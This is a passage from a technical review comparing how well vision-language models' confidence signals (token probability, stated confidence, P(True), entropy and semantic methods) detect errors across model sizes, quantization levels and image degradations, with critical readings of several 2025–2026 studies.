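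These AUROCs are based on very few errors. Qwen2-VL-2B made one mistake on the clean photographs, so its AUROC of 0.92 means that this answer had a lower token probability than 92% of the right ones. It made two mistakes or fewer in 11 of the 19 conditions. With mild compression it again made only one, and stated confidence had an AUROC of 1.00. Ferdous gives a 95% interval of 1.00 to 1.00 for that result, calculated by resampling the same answers. This interval is far too narrow, because resampling one error cannot show whether stated confidence would be as low on a different one.

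The conditions with more errors provide better evidence. Under the strongest glare, Qwen2-VL-2B made 13 mistakes, and the AUROC was 0.91 for token probability and 0.69 for stated confidence. At the lowest resolution, it made eight mistakes, and the AUROC was 0.95 for token probability and 0.50 for stated confidence. The advantage of token probability in this model is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

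### From 2 to 7 billion parameters

That study left open whether the gap between the signals narrows in larger models. *Bigger or Cheaper?*, dated one day later, addresses this question by running the same test on three versions of Qwen2-VL. All three fit on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, and two store their parameters as 4-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones.

| Average over 19 conditions | 2B, 16-bit | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
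|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.935 |
| Replies with a usable confidence number | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC, token probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Gap between the two AUROCs | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

From the smaller to the larger 4-bit model, the AUROC of token probability rose by 0.18 and that of stated confidence by 0.08. The 7-billion-parameter model always gave a number when asked for its confidence, but in 8 of the 19 conditions that number had an AUROC of 0.60 or less. *Bigger or Cheaper?* concludes that the gap between the two measures widens with size, and that larger models become more fluent in stating confidence without becoming much more truthful.

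The 16-bit results in the same table undermine the first half of that conclusion. The small model had a gap of 0.39 at 16 bits, wider than the large model's 0.29 at 4 bits. The gap appears to grow with model size only when the small model is also run at 4 bits, where its token probabilities had already lost much of their value. From the 16-bit small model to the 4-bit large one, a comparison that puts the large model at a disadvantage, token probability gained 0.03 and stated confidence gained 0.13.

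The comparison lacks a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, the gap between that model's token probability and stated confidence could be wider than 0.39 only if its stated confidence had an AUROC below 0.61. That is possible, but the 4-bit version already reached 0.69, so the gap on this test is more likely to narrow with size than to widen. The food questions are also easy to rank by token probability, which leaves a larger model almost no room to improve on an AUROC of 0.95.

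### What quantization does to confidence

*Post-training quantization* stores a trained model's parameters with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into small blocks, stores a scale for each block, and rounds every parameter to the nearest of 16 levels on that scale. The format used in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, NF4, spaces the levels to suit the bell-shaped distribution that parameters tend to follow. Going from 16 bits to 4 saves about three quarters of the memory, so a graphics card that can run a small unquantized model can often run a larger quantized one instead.

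Rounding a model's parameters makes small changes to the scores that determine each token's probability. Suppose the model chooses between two answers to each question. On one question it picks the right answer, which scores 3 points above the alternative, and on another it picks the wrong answer, which scores 2 points above. The softmax turns these gaps into probabilities of 0.95 and 0.88, so the right answer has the higher confidence. If rounding changes the gaps to 2 and 2.5, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.92. The model still picks the same answers, so accuracy does not change, but the wrong answer now has the higher confidence. This is one way the 2-billion-parameter model could lose only 1.6 percentage points of accuracy while its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.80.

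Format may also explain some of the fall. The quantized small model left out the confidence number in about a third of its replies and often wrote only the name of the dish. In those bare replies, the first token's probability depends on the choice of format as well as the choice of food, whereas in a reply that begins with "Answer:", the format is already fixed when the model names the food. If the model is about equally likely to begin with "Answer" and with "beignets", then "beignets" gets a probability of around 0.5 even if the model would name no other food. Ranking bare and formatted replies together would lower the AUROC even if the probabilities still held the same information about the dish. Scoring the formatted replies separately would show how much this matters. The missing numbers also affect stated confidence, whose AUROC of 0.61 can be based only on the replies that included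 one.

Larger models may lose less when quantized. In *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs*, Kurz, Wieczorek and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL on VQAv2, a large set of short questions about everyday photographs, using the product of the token probabilities as confidence. The model's ECE rose from 0.035 at 16 bits to 0.037 or 0.040 at 4 bits, depending on the rounding method. The share of questions it could answer while keeping errors to 1% fell from 42.6% to 41.1% or 39.5%. That share fell further for Idefics3, an 8-billion-parameter model from another developer, from 23.6% to 18.0% or 16.3%. Neither rounding method was NF4, so the results do not carry over exactly to it.

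If the larger Qwen2-VL tolerates 4-bit storage better, much of the rise from 0.80 to 0.98 comes from that tolerance rather than from a better ability to detect its own errors. This distinction matters a great deal for the general question about size, but hardly at all for someone choosing between models for a 16 GB card, because the quantized large model was the best of the three on both signals. *Bigger or Cheaper?* sensibly recommends it.

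### Thresholds that meet bad photographs

Developers have to set a deployed system's confidence threshold in advance, usually on good data. *Bigger or Cheaper?* imitates this by setting a token probability threshold that accepts 90% of the clean photographs, then applying the same threshold to the damaged ones.

| Model | Condition | Questions answered | Accuracy among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
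| 2B, 4-bit | Clean | 90% | 98% |
| 2B, 4-bit | Strongest glare | 65% | 82% |
| 2B, 4-bit | Darkest | 48% | 88% |
| 7B, 4-bit | Clean | 90% | 100% |
| 7B, 4-bit | Strongest glare | 44% | 100% |
| 7B, 4-bit | Darkest | 39% | 100% |

The larger model accepted no wrong answers in any condition, while the smaller one accepted 12 per hundred photographs under strong glare and 6 in the dark. This is the most useful result in either study because it concerns decisions rather than an average over thresholds. In the darkest condition, however, the larger model withheld 41 of its 80 right answers along with its 20 wrong ones.

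No errors in 39 answers is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. The damaged pictures were versions of the same 100 photographs used to set the threshold, so a system might do worse on new dishes in poor light. The table leaves out the 16-bit small model, whose AUROC of 0.95 suggests that its threshold might have held up nearly as well. If so, the contrast would again be due more to quantization than to size.

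Stated confidence would have been a poor basis for the same decisions. In all three low-light conditions, the larger model's stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.56, close to chance. This failure is easy to miss in calibration scores. Over the whole test, the 16-bit small model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011, better than the 0.053 of its token probabilities. The model stated about 90% for almost every photograph and was right about 90% of the time, much like model A in the earlier toy example. The low ECE must come from pooling the conditions, which lets underconfidence on clean photographs cancel overconfidence on dark ones.

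### Two results for the same dark photographs

Severe low light produced the worst failure in the first study. In the darkest condition, which reduced brightness to 15% and added noise, the accuracy of the 16-bit Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Its average stated confidence fell by only 0.029 and its token probability by 0.057. The ECE was 0.650 for stated confidence and 0.606 for token probability. Token probability, though useful elsewhere, had an AUROC of 0.62, with an interval that included chance. SmolVLM failed similarly, with 42% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.54.

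Recalibrating Qwen2-VL-2B on clean photographs made its stated confidence less well calibrated in the dark. Ferdous fitted a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds, so a confidence of 0.90 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.988 (81 to 1). On clean photographs, the model was 99% accurate but gave a confidence of about 90%, and the correction reduced its ECE from 0.090 to 0.002. In the dark, the model's confidence needed to be lowered instead, and its ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

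But *Bigger or Cheaper?* reports 60% accuracy, not 22%, for the same model, precision and condition. Both studies used the same prompt and drew their Food101 photographs with the same random seed.

One possible cause is scoring. The first study extracted the text after "Answer:", while the second also accepted a reply that gave only the name of the dish. If the model dropped the format in the dark, the first study would have marked right answers wrong. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the second study the 16-bit model gave a confidence number in 99% of its replies, which leaves at most about 28 replies without one across all conditions, fewer than the 38 additional right answers in this condition alone. (The model could have kept the confidence line and dropped only the word "Answer", but then the scoring problem would be a strange one.)

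More lenient scoring also cannot explain why accuracy was lower in the second study in the other 18 conditions, averaging about 92% compared with 96% in the first. Something else must have differed, perhaps the incorrect answer options offered with each photograph, the strength of the added noise or how the software resized the images. Neither study gives the strength of the noise.

The 38-percentage-point discrepancy is larger than the effect of size in this condition, where accuracy rose from 59% for the smaller 4-bit model to 80% for the larger one. Both studies conclude that a system that may receive very dark images should check image quality before the model answers, which is sound advice whichever figure is right. It remains unclear how badly a 2-billion-parameter model's confidence fails on very dark images and how much a larger model reduces that failure.

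### Size and the two signals on other questions

Both studies used one kind of question, and only one model family appears at more than one size. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) provides a second comparison for token probability, between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. On MMVP, which asks about visual details that CLIP-type encoders tend to miss, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.67 and accuracy from 55% to 75%. With about 300 answers in each sample, these increases are unlikely to be due to chance.

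AUROC also rose on POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture (0.71 to 0.82), and on HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions and charts (0.54 to 0.61). These results are weaker evidence because Zhang could score only the replies that contained a recognizable answer. There were 167 from the smaller model and 496 from the larger on POPE, and 81 and 165 on HallusionBench, where a difference of 0.07 could easily be noise. Still, the MMVP result supports the view that size makes token probability a better confidence signal, and the smaller model's signal on those questions was no better than chance. An AUROC of 0.98 on food photographs is clearly a poor guide to performance on harder visual questions.

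The closest thing to a second comparison for stated confidence is GPT-4o against GPT-4o mini, whose sizes OpenAI has not published. In tests by Dang and colleagues, GPT-4o had the higher AUROC for token probability on all six benchmarks, although both models were close to chance on AI2D. GPT-4o's stated confidence ranked answers better than GPT-4o mini's on ConBench (0.78 against 0.65) but worse on MMBench (0.70 against 0.78) and MMStar (0.59 against 0.62). These results fit the idea that token probability benefits more reliably from size than stated confidence does, but the models may differ in many ways besides size.

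### A model that is 99.9% sure of everything

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, March 2026) seems to contradict all of this. It found that token probability was not useful in a 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. On 2,000 questions from VQAv2, every answer had a confidence above 0.9, and the average was 0.999. Only 55.6% of the answers counted as right, which gives an ECE of 0.443. Such confidence is *saturated*, meaning it is so close to its maximum that it barely differs between easy and hard questions.

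Erol's conclusion that the signal has no value for deciding when to defer goes further than the evidence. If right answers had a confidence of 0.9999 and wrong ones 0.998, the average would still be about 0.999, and a threshold between them would separate them perfectly, as with model C in the toy example. The signal is worthless for ranking only if the values are identical or their tiny differences are unrelated to correctness. An AUROC would show whether the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, but the study measured only calibration.

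There is also reason to doubt that these were the model's own probabilities. The model captioned 2,000 photographs with an average confidence of 0.998, calculated as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. At 0.998 per token, a 20-token caption has a total probability of 0.96, so the model would write exactly the same caption 96 times out of 100. That is implausible because captions can be worded in so many ways. One describes two people at a bus stop "with modern buildings and palm trees in the background". Erol suggests that saturation may arise because short answers leave the model little choice of words, but that would not explain the high confidence on captions. SmolVLM2, the other model in the study, mostly had confidences between 0.37 and 0.63 on its captions, which is more like what free text should produce.

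A low temperature setting could produce such numbers. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.1 turns a choice of 0.7 against 0.3 into 0.9998 against 0.0002. The study's software library can return token scores from before or after such processing, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the output named "scores" as processed. If the program read that output at a low temperature, nearly every token would look certain. This explanation is a conjecture, but Seifi and colleagues saw a milder form of the effect when they compared entropy at low and high temperatures.

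Other results for similar models make a general failure at 7 billion parameters unlikely. Dang and colleagues found that the token probabilities of Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an ECE of 0.044 and an AUROC of 0.90 on MMBench. Kurz and colleagues found that the previous generation, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored about 82% on VQAv2 itself and was well calibrated there, even at 4 bits.

That makes the 55.6% accuracy look too low. The model often replied in whole sentences, and Erol counted a reply as right only if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. A reply such as "the boats are seaworthy" would count as wrong when the reference answer is "yes". With 82% accuracy and the same confidence, the ECE would have been about 0.18 instead of 0.443.

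The study is even weaker as a comparison of model sizes. SmolVLM2 has about 500 million parameters, comes from a different developer and ran at 16 bits, so the two models differed in size, architecture and precision. SmolVLM2 had the lower ECE on VQAv2, at 0.228, but the larger model had the lower ECE on captions, at 0.087 compared with 0.431. However, a caption counted as correct if it shared a single content word with the reference, so both models scored above 90% and the more confident model was bound to look well calibrated.

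The smaller model had better ECE on VQAv2, but its confidence did little to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was between 42% and 50% at nearly every confidence level from 0.4 to 0.9, and rose to 72% only above 0.9. Those figures imply an AUROC of about 0.56.

Erol also ran the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, along with a 3-billion-parameter version, but only to compare accuracy on 100 blurred photographs. Blur did not reduce the accuracy of the 16-bit 7-billion-parameter model, but it reduced the accuracy of the 4-bit version by three percentage points and that of the 3-billion-parameter model by four. Measuring the confidence of these three models would have separated the effects of size and precision far better than the comparison with SmolVLM2.

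## Asking a model to judge its own answer

The confidence a model states is often a default number, and the token probability of a long answer also reflects wording choices unrelated to correctness. P(True) partly avoids both problems by asking the model whether its answer is right and using the token probabilities of its reply as the confidence score. When Seifi and colleagues compared methods on twelve vision-language models, P(True) was the only one whose ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones clearly improved with size. It is much less certain that this means larger models are better at judging their own answers.

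### From answer to probability

Seifi and colleagues used the prompt that Kadavath and colleagues wrote for text-only models, which repeats the question, presents the model's reply as a "possible answer" and offers the options (A) True and (B) False. The software reads the probabilities of the next token and adds up the different ways of writing each option, such as "A" and "True". It then divides the total for True, $m_T$, by the sum of the totals for True and False:

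$$P(\text{True})=\frac{m_T}{m_T+m_F}$$

Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.54, "True" 0.06, "B" 0.18 and "False" 0.02, and the remaining 0.20 goes to other words. P(True) is then (0.54 + 0.06)/0.80 = 0.75. Without the division, a model that often starts its replies with other words would look unsure of every answer.

The software has to read these probabilities before applying the filters that text generation normally uses. A common filter keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their probabilities total at least 90%. If True had 95%, the filter would delete False and the score would be exactly 1.

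P(True) can separate two answers that the model would call true, for example if one gets a probability of 0.98 and the other 0.60. A confidence percentage written by the model usually loses that difference. When asked for a percentage, the same models gave the maximum in 81% of readable replies, and about 10% of replies had no readable number. Larger models did not do better, as the share of maximum ratings averaged 73% at 2 billion parameters and 84% in the largest size class. Across all tests, AUROC was 0.60 for the written percentage and 0.71 for P(True).

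The researchers also tried telling the models to reply "unknown" if they could not answer confidently. For a yes-or-no signal like this, AUROC depends only on how often the model gives up on wrong answers ($w$) and on right ones ($r$):

$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(w-r)$$

The average was again 0.60, so the models gave up on wrong answers about 20 percentage points more often than on right ones. They gave up on only about 8% of all questions, which left most errors unflagged.

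### Three sizes in four model generations

The twelve models come from four generations, InternVL2, InternVL3.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, with three sizes of each. All ran at 16-bit precision, so quantization does not distort the comparison. Two of the five benchmarks, ScienceQA and MMMU, are multiple-choice. The other three are MM-Vet, which calls for concise free-form answers; 200 questions from FSVQA, which call for full sentences; and LLaVA-Bench, which has 60 open-ended tasks. The models also answered MM-Vet's 218 questions a second time with an instruction to answer at length, making six test sets. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference.

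Besides verbal methods such as P(True), the study covered token-level methods, which use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and semantic methods, which compare the meanings of several sampled answers. The best semantic method was kernel language entropy (KLE). Unlike semantic entropy, it also counts partial agreement, where one answer implies the other but not the reverse. The table gives average AUROCs over the six sets. "Entropy" in the table means the entropy of the most uncertain token, measured in an extra pass at temperature 1.

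| Model | Accuracy | P(True) | Entropy | KLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-2B | 49.5% | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| InternVL2-8B | 57.3% | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| InternVL2-26B | 62.9% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 57.8% | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 67.4% | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 70.7% | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 48.0% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 61.2% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
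| Qwen2-VL-72B | 67.7% | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 54.4% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.8% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.1% | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

P(True) averaged 0.66 in the smallest size class, 0.71 in the middle one and 0.75 in the largest, while the averages for the other two methods hardly changed. The gain was uneven, and in InternVL3.5 a model nineteen times as large as the smaller one scored only 0.03 higher.

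The gain from size was also uneven across benchmarks. From the smallest class to the largest, the average AUROC of P(True) rose by about 0.13 on MMMU, 0.07 on the long version of MM-Vet and 0.05 on the short version, but barely changed on FSVQA (0.71 to 0.72). The overall average implies a rise of roughly 0.2 on ScienceQA. Size helped most on multiple-choice questions, where checking a chosen option is close to solving the problem again. It made little difference on sentence-length answers, the only category in which P(True) had the best AUROC of all the methods.

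Over all six sets, P(True) caught up with KLE in the largest models but did not really surpass it. Its average lead there was about 0.01, all of it from Qwen3-VL-32B. However, P(True) needs much less computation, since KLE takes ten extra answers and up to 90 comparisons by a separate language model.

*VL-Calibration* (Xiao et al.) reports a much weaker result for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. On a set of mostly mathematical benchmarks, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.569 and an ECE of 0.388. But this mixture-of-experts model uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so it may belong with the small models.

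Evidence from text-only models is mixed too. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that self-checking was better in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 1.5 billion, but an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was not as reliable. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) concludes that self-evaluation does not depend on size. With plain P(True), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a clearly higher AUROC than the 3-billion-parameter Ministral on one of the paper's three tests (0.71 against 0.57) and a slightly lower one on the other two. The paper's five models come from different families, so this is weaker evidence about size than the comparison within four model generations.

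### Why answer length changes the best method

| Average AUROC, all twelve models | Short | Sentence | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Entropy, temperature 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Entropy, temperature 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| KLE | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Written percentage | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| "Unknown" | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Entropy works on short answers because the uncertain token is usually the answer itself. If a model is split 60 to 40 between "red" and "orange", the entropy at that token is 0.67. In a long answer, the model may also face an even choice among five ways to start a sentence, which has an entropy of 1.61 but is unrelated to the color. A score based on the most uncertain token would then measure uncertainty about the phrasing instead of the color.

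The two versions of MM-Vet isolate the effect of answer length because they have the same questions and images and nearly the same average accuracy. Going from concise to long answers lowered the AUROC of entropy from 0.74 to 0.57 and that of KLE only from 0.81 to 0.75, but raised that of P(True) from 0.63 to 0.73. Seifi and colleagues suggest that P(True) improves because a complete answer gives the model more to evaluate than a single word does.

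They also removed the options from ScienceQA and MMMU while keeping the answers short. Accuracy dropped from 65% to 36%, but entropy at temperature 1 and the semantic methods still performed best. Answer length therefore seems to matter more than whether the question is multiple-choice.

On long answers the order also changed with size:

| Long answers | AUROC, 2B | AUROC, 7–8B | AUROC, 26–72B | Coverage at 20% risk, 26–72B |
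|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 53% |
| VL-Uncertainty | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 45% |
| KLE | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 48% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 41% |
| Entropy, temperature 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 11% |

VL-Uncertainty is a sampling method that blurs the image and rewords the question before each sample. P(True) beat VL-Uncertainty by 0.03 and KLE by 0.04 in the largest models.

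Part of that lead may come from truncated answers. The researchers capped answers at 170 tokens, and the Qwen3-VL models reached the cap on almost all long-form prompts. All three Qwen3-VL models were 8 to 9 percentage points less accurate on the long version of MM-Vet than on the short one, while the other nine models gained about 2 points on average. This suggests that some Qwen3-VL answers were cut off before they answered the question. A model can mark such an answer false because it is incomplete, without judging whether it knows the answer. P(True) had its biggest advantage on Qwen3-VL-32B, with an AUROC of 0.83 on the long MM-Vet questions against at most 0.70 for any sampling method. In InternVL3.5, P(True) did not improve with size on those questions. Its AUROC was 0.75 at 2 billion parameters and 0.72 at 38 billion.

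### Reading entropy at the right temperature

The models wrote their answers at a temperature of 0.1. Entropy from that pass ranked short answers much worse than entropy from the extra pass at temperature 1. Seifi and colleagues attribute this to the low temperature, which makes the distribution so sharp that nearly every entropy falls close to zero.

Sharpening alone need not hurt AUROC, because a close split between two tokens still has higher entropy than a lopsided one. Their settings suggest a more specific cause, which is that many answers tie with the same entropy. They computed entropy after a filter that keeps only the top 90% of the probability. At a temperature of 0.1, a split of 56 to 44 between two tokens becomes about 92 to 8, so the filter deletes the second token and the entropy is exactly zero, the same as for a split of 99 to 1. At temperature 1, the filter does this only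 to splits of 90 to 10 or more extreme.

The extra pass can also produce a different answer from the first, and the researchers treat this as part of the signal. The method therefore partly resembles checking whether two samples agree. It did not work better with larger models, since the average AUROC of entropy at temperature 1 was almost the same in all three size classes.

### Size, method and coverage

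Seifi and colleagues conclude that ranking depends more on the method than on the model. AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 across methods, but only from 0.67 to 0.75 across models. I would not rely much on that contrast, because each model's AUROC is an average over P(True), entropy and KLE, and only P(True) improves with size.

P(True) alone ranged from 0.61 to 0.77 across the twelve models, a range as wide as the spread between methods. How much a larger model helps therefore depends on the method.

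With P(True), coverage at 20% risk (at most one answer in five wrong) averaged 29% in the smallest class, 47% in the middle one and 60% in the largest. Much of that rise comes from higher accuracy, since coverage with entropy also rose, from 25% to 45%, although entropy's AUROC stayed flat. If higher accuracy alone adds about 20 points, better ranking accounts for roughly a third of the 31-point gain with P(True).

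Even a perfect ranking has a limit. It would accept every right answer and then add wrong ones until they made up the permitted share $r$ of the total, so with accuracy $a$ the highest possible coverage is

$$\text{Cov}_{\max}=\frac{a}{1-r}$$

(or 100%, if that is smaller). The averages over all twelve models fall well short of this limit:

| Answers | Highest possible coverage | Best single method |
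|---|---|---|
| Short | 78% | 51% (KLE) |
| Sentence | 86% | 65% (P(True)) |
| Long | 70% | 36% (P(True)) |

Seifi and colleagues conclude that no method is ready for safe deployment, and the figures support that conclusion. Tolerating an error rate of one in five is already lenient, and these coverage figures depend on the best threshold for each test set, chosen using the correct answers.

They also tested thresholds set beforehand, fitting one for each model and method on a small mixed sample. In the largest models, using P(True) with these thresholds correctly accepted or rejected answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 67.6% for accepting every answer. The gain was larger in the smallest models (63.3% against 52.4%), which make more errors to catch.

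The researchers combined methods by using entropy for answers of up to five words and P(True) for longer ones, and treating every "unknown" as a likely error. Compared with KLE alone, this improved the ranking, raising average AUROC from 0.74 to 0.79, but raised coverage by only two points, to 48%.

### Self-knowledge or better grading

Seifi and colleagues infer from the rise in P(True) that larger models are better at detecting their own errors. But each model judged only its own answers. A larger model has more knowledge of the subject, so it might be just as good at judging another model's answers.

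To separate the two explanations, each model has to judge both its own answers and another model's. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, did this with text-only models on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Without any training for the task, two models of similar size had these AUROCs:

| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B's answers | Llama3.1-8B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.565 | 0.520 |
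| Llama3.1-8B | 0.656 | 0.668 |

Llama was the better judge of both sets, by 0.12 on average. Self-knowledge would appear as an extra advantage when a model judges its own work. If $A_{JW}$ is the AUROC when model $J$ judges answers by model $W$, that advantage is

$$\tfrac12\big[(A_{QQ}+A_{LL})-(A_{LQ}+A_{QL})\big]=\tfrac12\,(1.233-1.176)\approx0.03$$

The choice of judge thus mattered about four times as much as whether the judge had written the answer.

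Xiao, Patil and colleagues also trained two models of about 70 billion parameters to predict whether answers were correct. Qwen2.5-72B, which was better at answering the questions, predicted the correctness of both models' answers better than Llama3-70B did. When the researchers hid the answers, being able to answer the questions helped less, and the two models predicted correctness about equally well. The researchers conclude that models have little special information about their own correctness.

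That may be too strong, because models tend to fail on the same questions, so one model's estimate of difficulty also predicts another's errors. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) looked only at questions on which text-only models disagreed. On factual questions, but not in mathematics, classifiers using a model's own internal states predicted its correctness better than classifiers using another model's. Studies of how well models describe their own behavior, rather than their correctness, also conflict. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that other models' self-reports predicted a model's behavior at least as well as its own did, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations were more informative than those of other models.

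*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) provides the closest evidence for vision-language models. Kim and Moon tested 27 open models of 2 to 31 billion parameters on kinds of visual task such as counting and reading charts. They removed the difficulty that all models share, then checked whether each model's confidence tracked its remaining strengths and weaknesses. A model's average token probability on five questions per kind of task had a correlation of 0.26 with those strengths and weaknesses, while other models' token probabilities had a correlation of about zero. When the models instead stated after answering how likely they were to be right, the correlation was only 0.13. Token probabilities therefore contain some self-knowledge, much of which is missing from the stated confidence. Kim and Moon did not use P(True), so whether it captures this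 self-knowledge remains untested.

A judge can also approve an answer because it sounds plausible, without using the image. *VAUQ* (2026) addresses this by scoring how much the image reduces a model's uncertainty, and reports better error detection than earlier methods that rely mainly on text.

A direct test of self-knowledge in vision-language models would have three models of different sizes from one family each judge the answers of all three. If the largest model ranks the smallest one's answers better than the smallest model does, the rise in P(True) reflects better grading. If each model does best on its own answers after allowing for its general skill as a judge, that is evidence of self-knowledge, and comparing the three models would show whether this advantage grows with size. Repeating the test without the image would show how much the judging depends on it. The first outcome would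 be useful in practice because a large model could check each of a small model's long answers in one short pass, using less compute than it would need to write them.

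## Whether confidence responds to wording and to the answer

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, proposed three measures of whether confidence stays the same when only the wording of a request or an answer changes, and whether it changes when the answer's meaning does. They applied these measures to text-only language models. Evidence from vision-language models is much more limited, and the closest study compares only two sizes, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

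### Three measures of change

*Robustness* in this section means robustness to wording: confidence keeps its value when the instructions change but the answer does not. To measure it, Xia and colleagues put each question to a model under several equivalent instructions and keep the instructions whose answers mean the same as the answer to a default one. If $c_{i,t}$ is the confidence for question $i$ under instruction $t$, and $I_i$ is the set of instructions kept, then

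$$\text{Robustness}=1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Std}\big(\{c_{i,t}:t\in I_i\}\big)$$

where Std is the standard deviation. The other two measures use a single instruction and several sampled answers, which a judge model sorts into groups by meaning. With $L_i$ for the largest group and $S_i$ for the smallest, *stability* is

$$\text{Stability}=1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Std}\big(\{c(y):y\in L_i\}\big)$$

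*Sensitivity* compares the differences in confidence between the two groups with the differences inside the largest one:

$$\text{Sensitivity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|D(L_i,S_i)-D(L_i,L_i)\big|$$

Here $D(A,B)$ is the average of $|c(y)-c(y')|$ over all pairs with $y$ from $A$ and $y'$ from $B$. Higher is better for all three, and none requires knowing which answers are right.

Suppose the question is the capital of Australia:

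| Source of the answer | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction 1 (default) | Canberra | 0.90 |
| Instruction 2 | Canberra | 0.90 |
| Instruction 3 | Canberra | 0.60 |
| Instruction 4 | Sydney | 0.70 |
| Sample 1 | Canberra | 0.90 |
| Sample 2 | It's Canberra | 0.80 |
| Sample 3 | Canberra, ACT | 0.70 |
| Sample 4 | Sydney | 0.40 |

Instruction 4 is excluded because it changed the answer. The other three confidences have a standard deviation of 0.14, so robustness is 0.86. The confidences for the three Canberra samples have a standard deviation of 0.08, so stability is 0.92. On average, the Canberra confidences differ from Sydney's 0.40 by 0.40 and from each other by 0.09 (counting each answer's zero difference from itself), so sensitivity is 0.31.

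A model that always reports 90% confidence would score a perfect 1 on robustness and stability but 0 on sensitivity. Its confidence would be useless for choosing between answers such as Canberra and Sydney, so high robustness is desirable only if sensitivity is also high.

The scores also don't depend on which answer the model favors. If we replace every confidence $c$ in the example with $1-c$, Sydney becomes the favored answer and all three scores stay the same.

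### Knowing only how hard the question is

Xia and colleagues used a simulation to show what ECE and AUROC miss. They gave each of 100,000 questions a random difficulty $d$ between 0 and 1, and simulated ten answers per question, each right with probability $1-d$. They then scored four artificial estimators:

| Estimator | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows whether each answer is right | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
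| Knows only the question's difficulty | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Picks 0 or 1 at random, according to difficulty | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The estimator that knows only the difficulty gives all ten answers to a question the same confidence, $p=1-d$. It still has an AUROC of 0.83, because right answers come mostly from easy questions. Among right answers the confidence has density $2p$, and a share $2p-p^2$ of the wrong answers have a confidence below $p$, so

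$$\text{AUROC}=\int_0^1 2p\,(2p-p^2)\,dp=\tfrac43-\tfrac12=\tfrac56$$

Confidence that does not depend on the answer can still be useful for deciding which questions to answer, so Xia and colleagues' description of it as uninformative in practice is too strong. A system that answered only the questions with $p$ above 0.8 would reduce its error rate from 50% to 10%, which is enough for many uses of deferral. Such an estimator does fail when someone has to choose among several answers to one question, or wants to check an answer from elsewhere.

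### Ten estimators on text-only models

Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on GPT-4o and ten open language models with 7 to 123 billion parameters. They used 1,000 short factual questions from each of four sets (Natural Questions, SciQ, TriviaQA and PopQA). They tested robustness with ten instructions, and stability and sensitivity with ten sampled answers per question. GPT-4o grouped the answers by meaning, and two people who checked 200 of its judgments approved about 97% of the groupings. The estimators did not include agreement among samples, because the new measures themselves need several samples.

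The table gives averages over the four question sets for six of the estimators. Platt scaling is a recalibration method that fits a simple curve to the scores. The two probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", reads them at the end of the question, before the answer, and SAPLMA reads them at the end of the answer.

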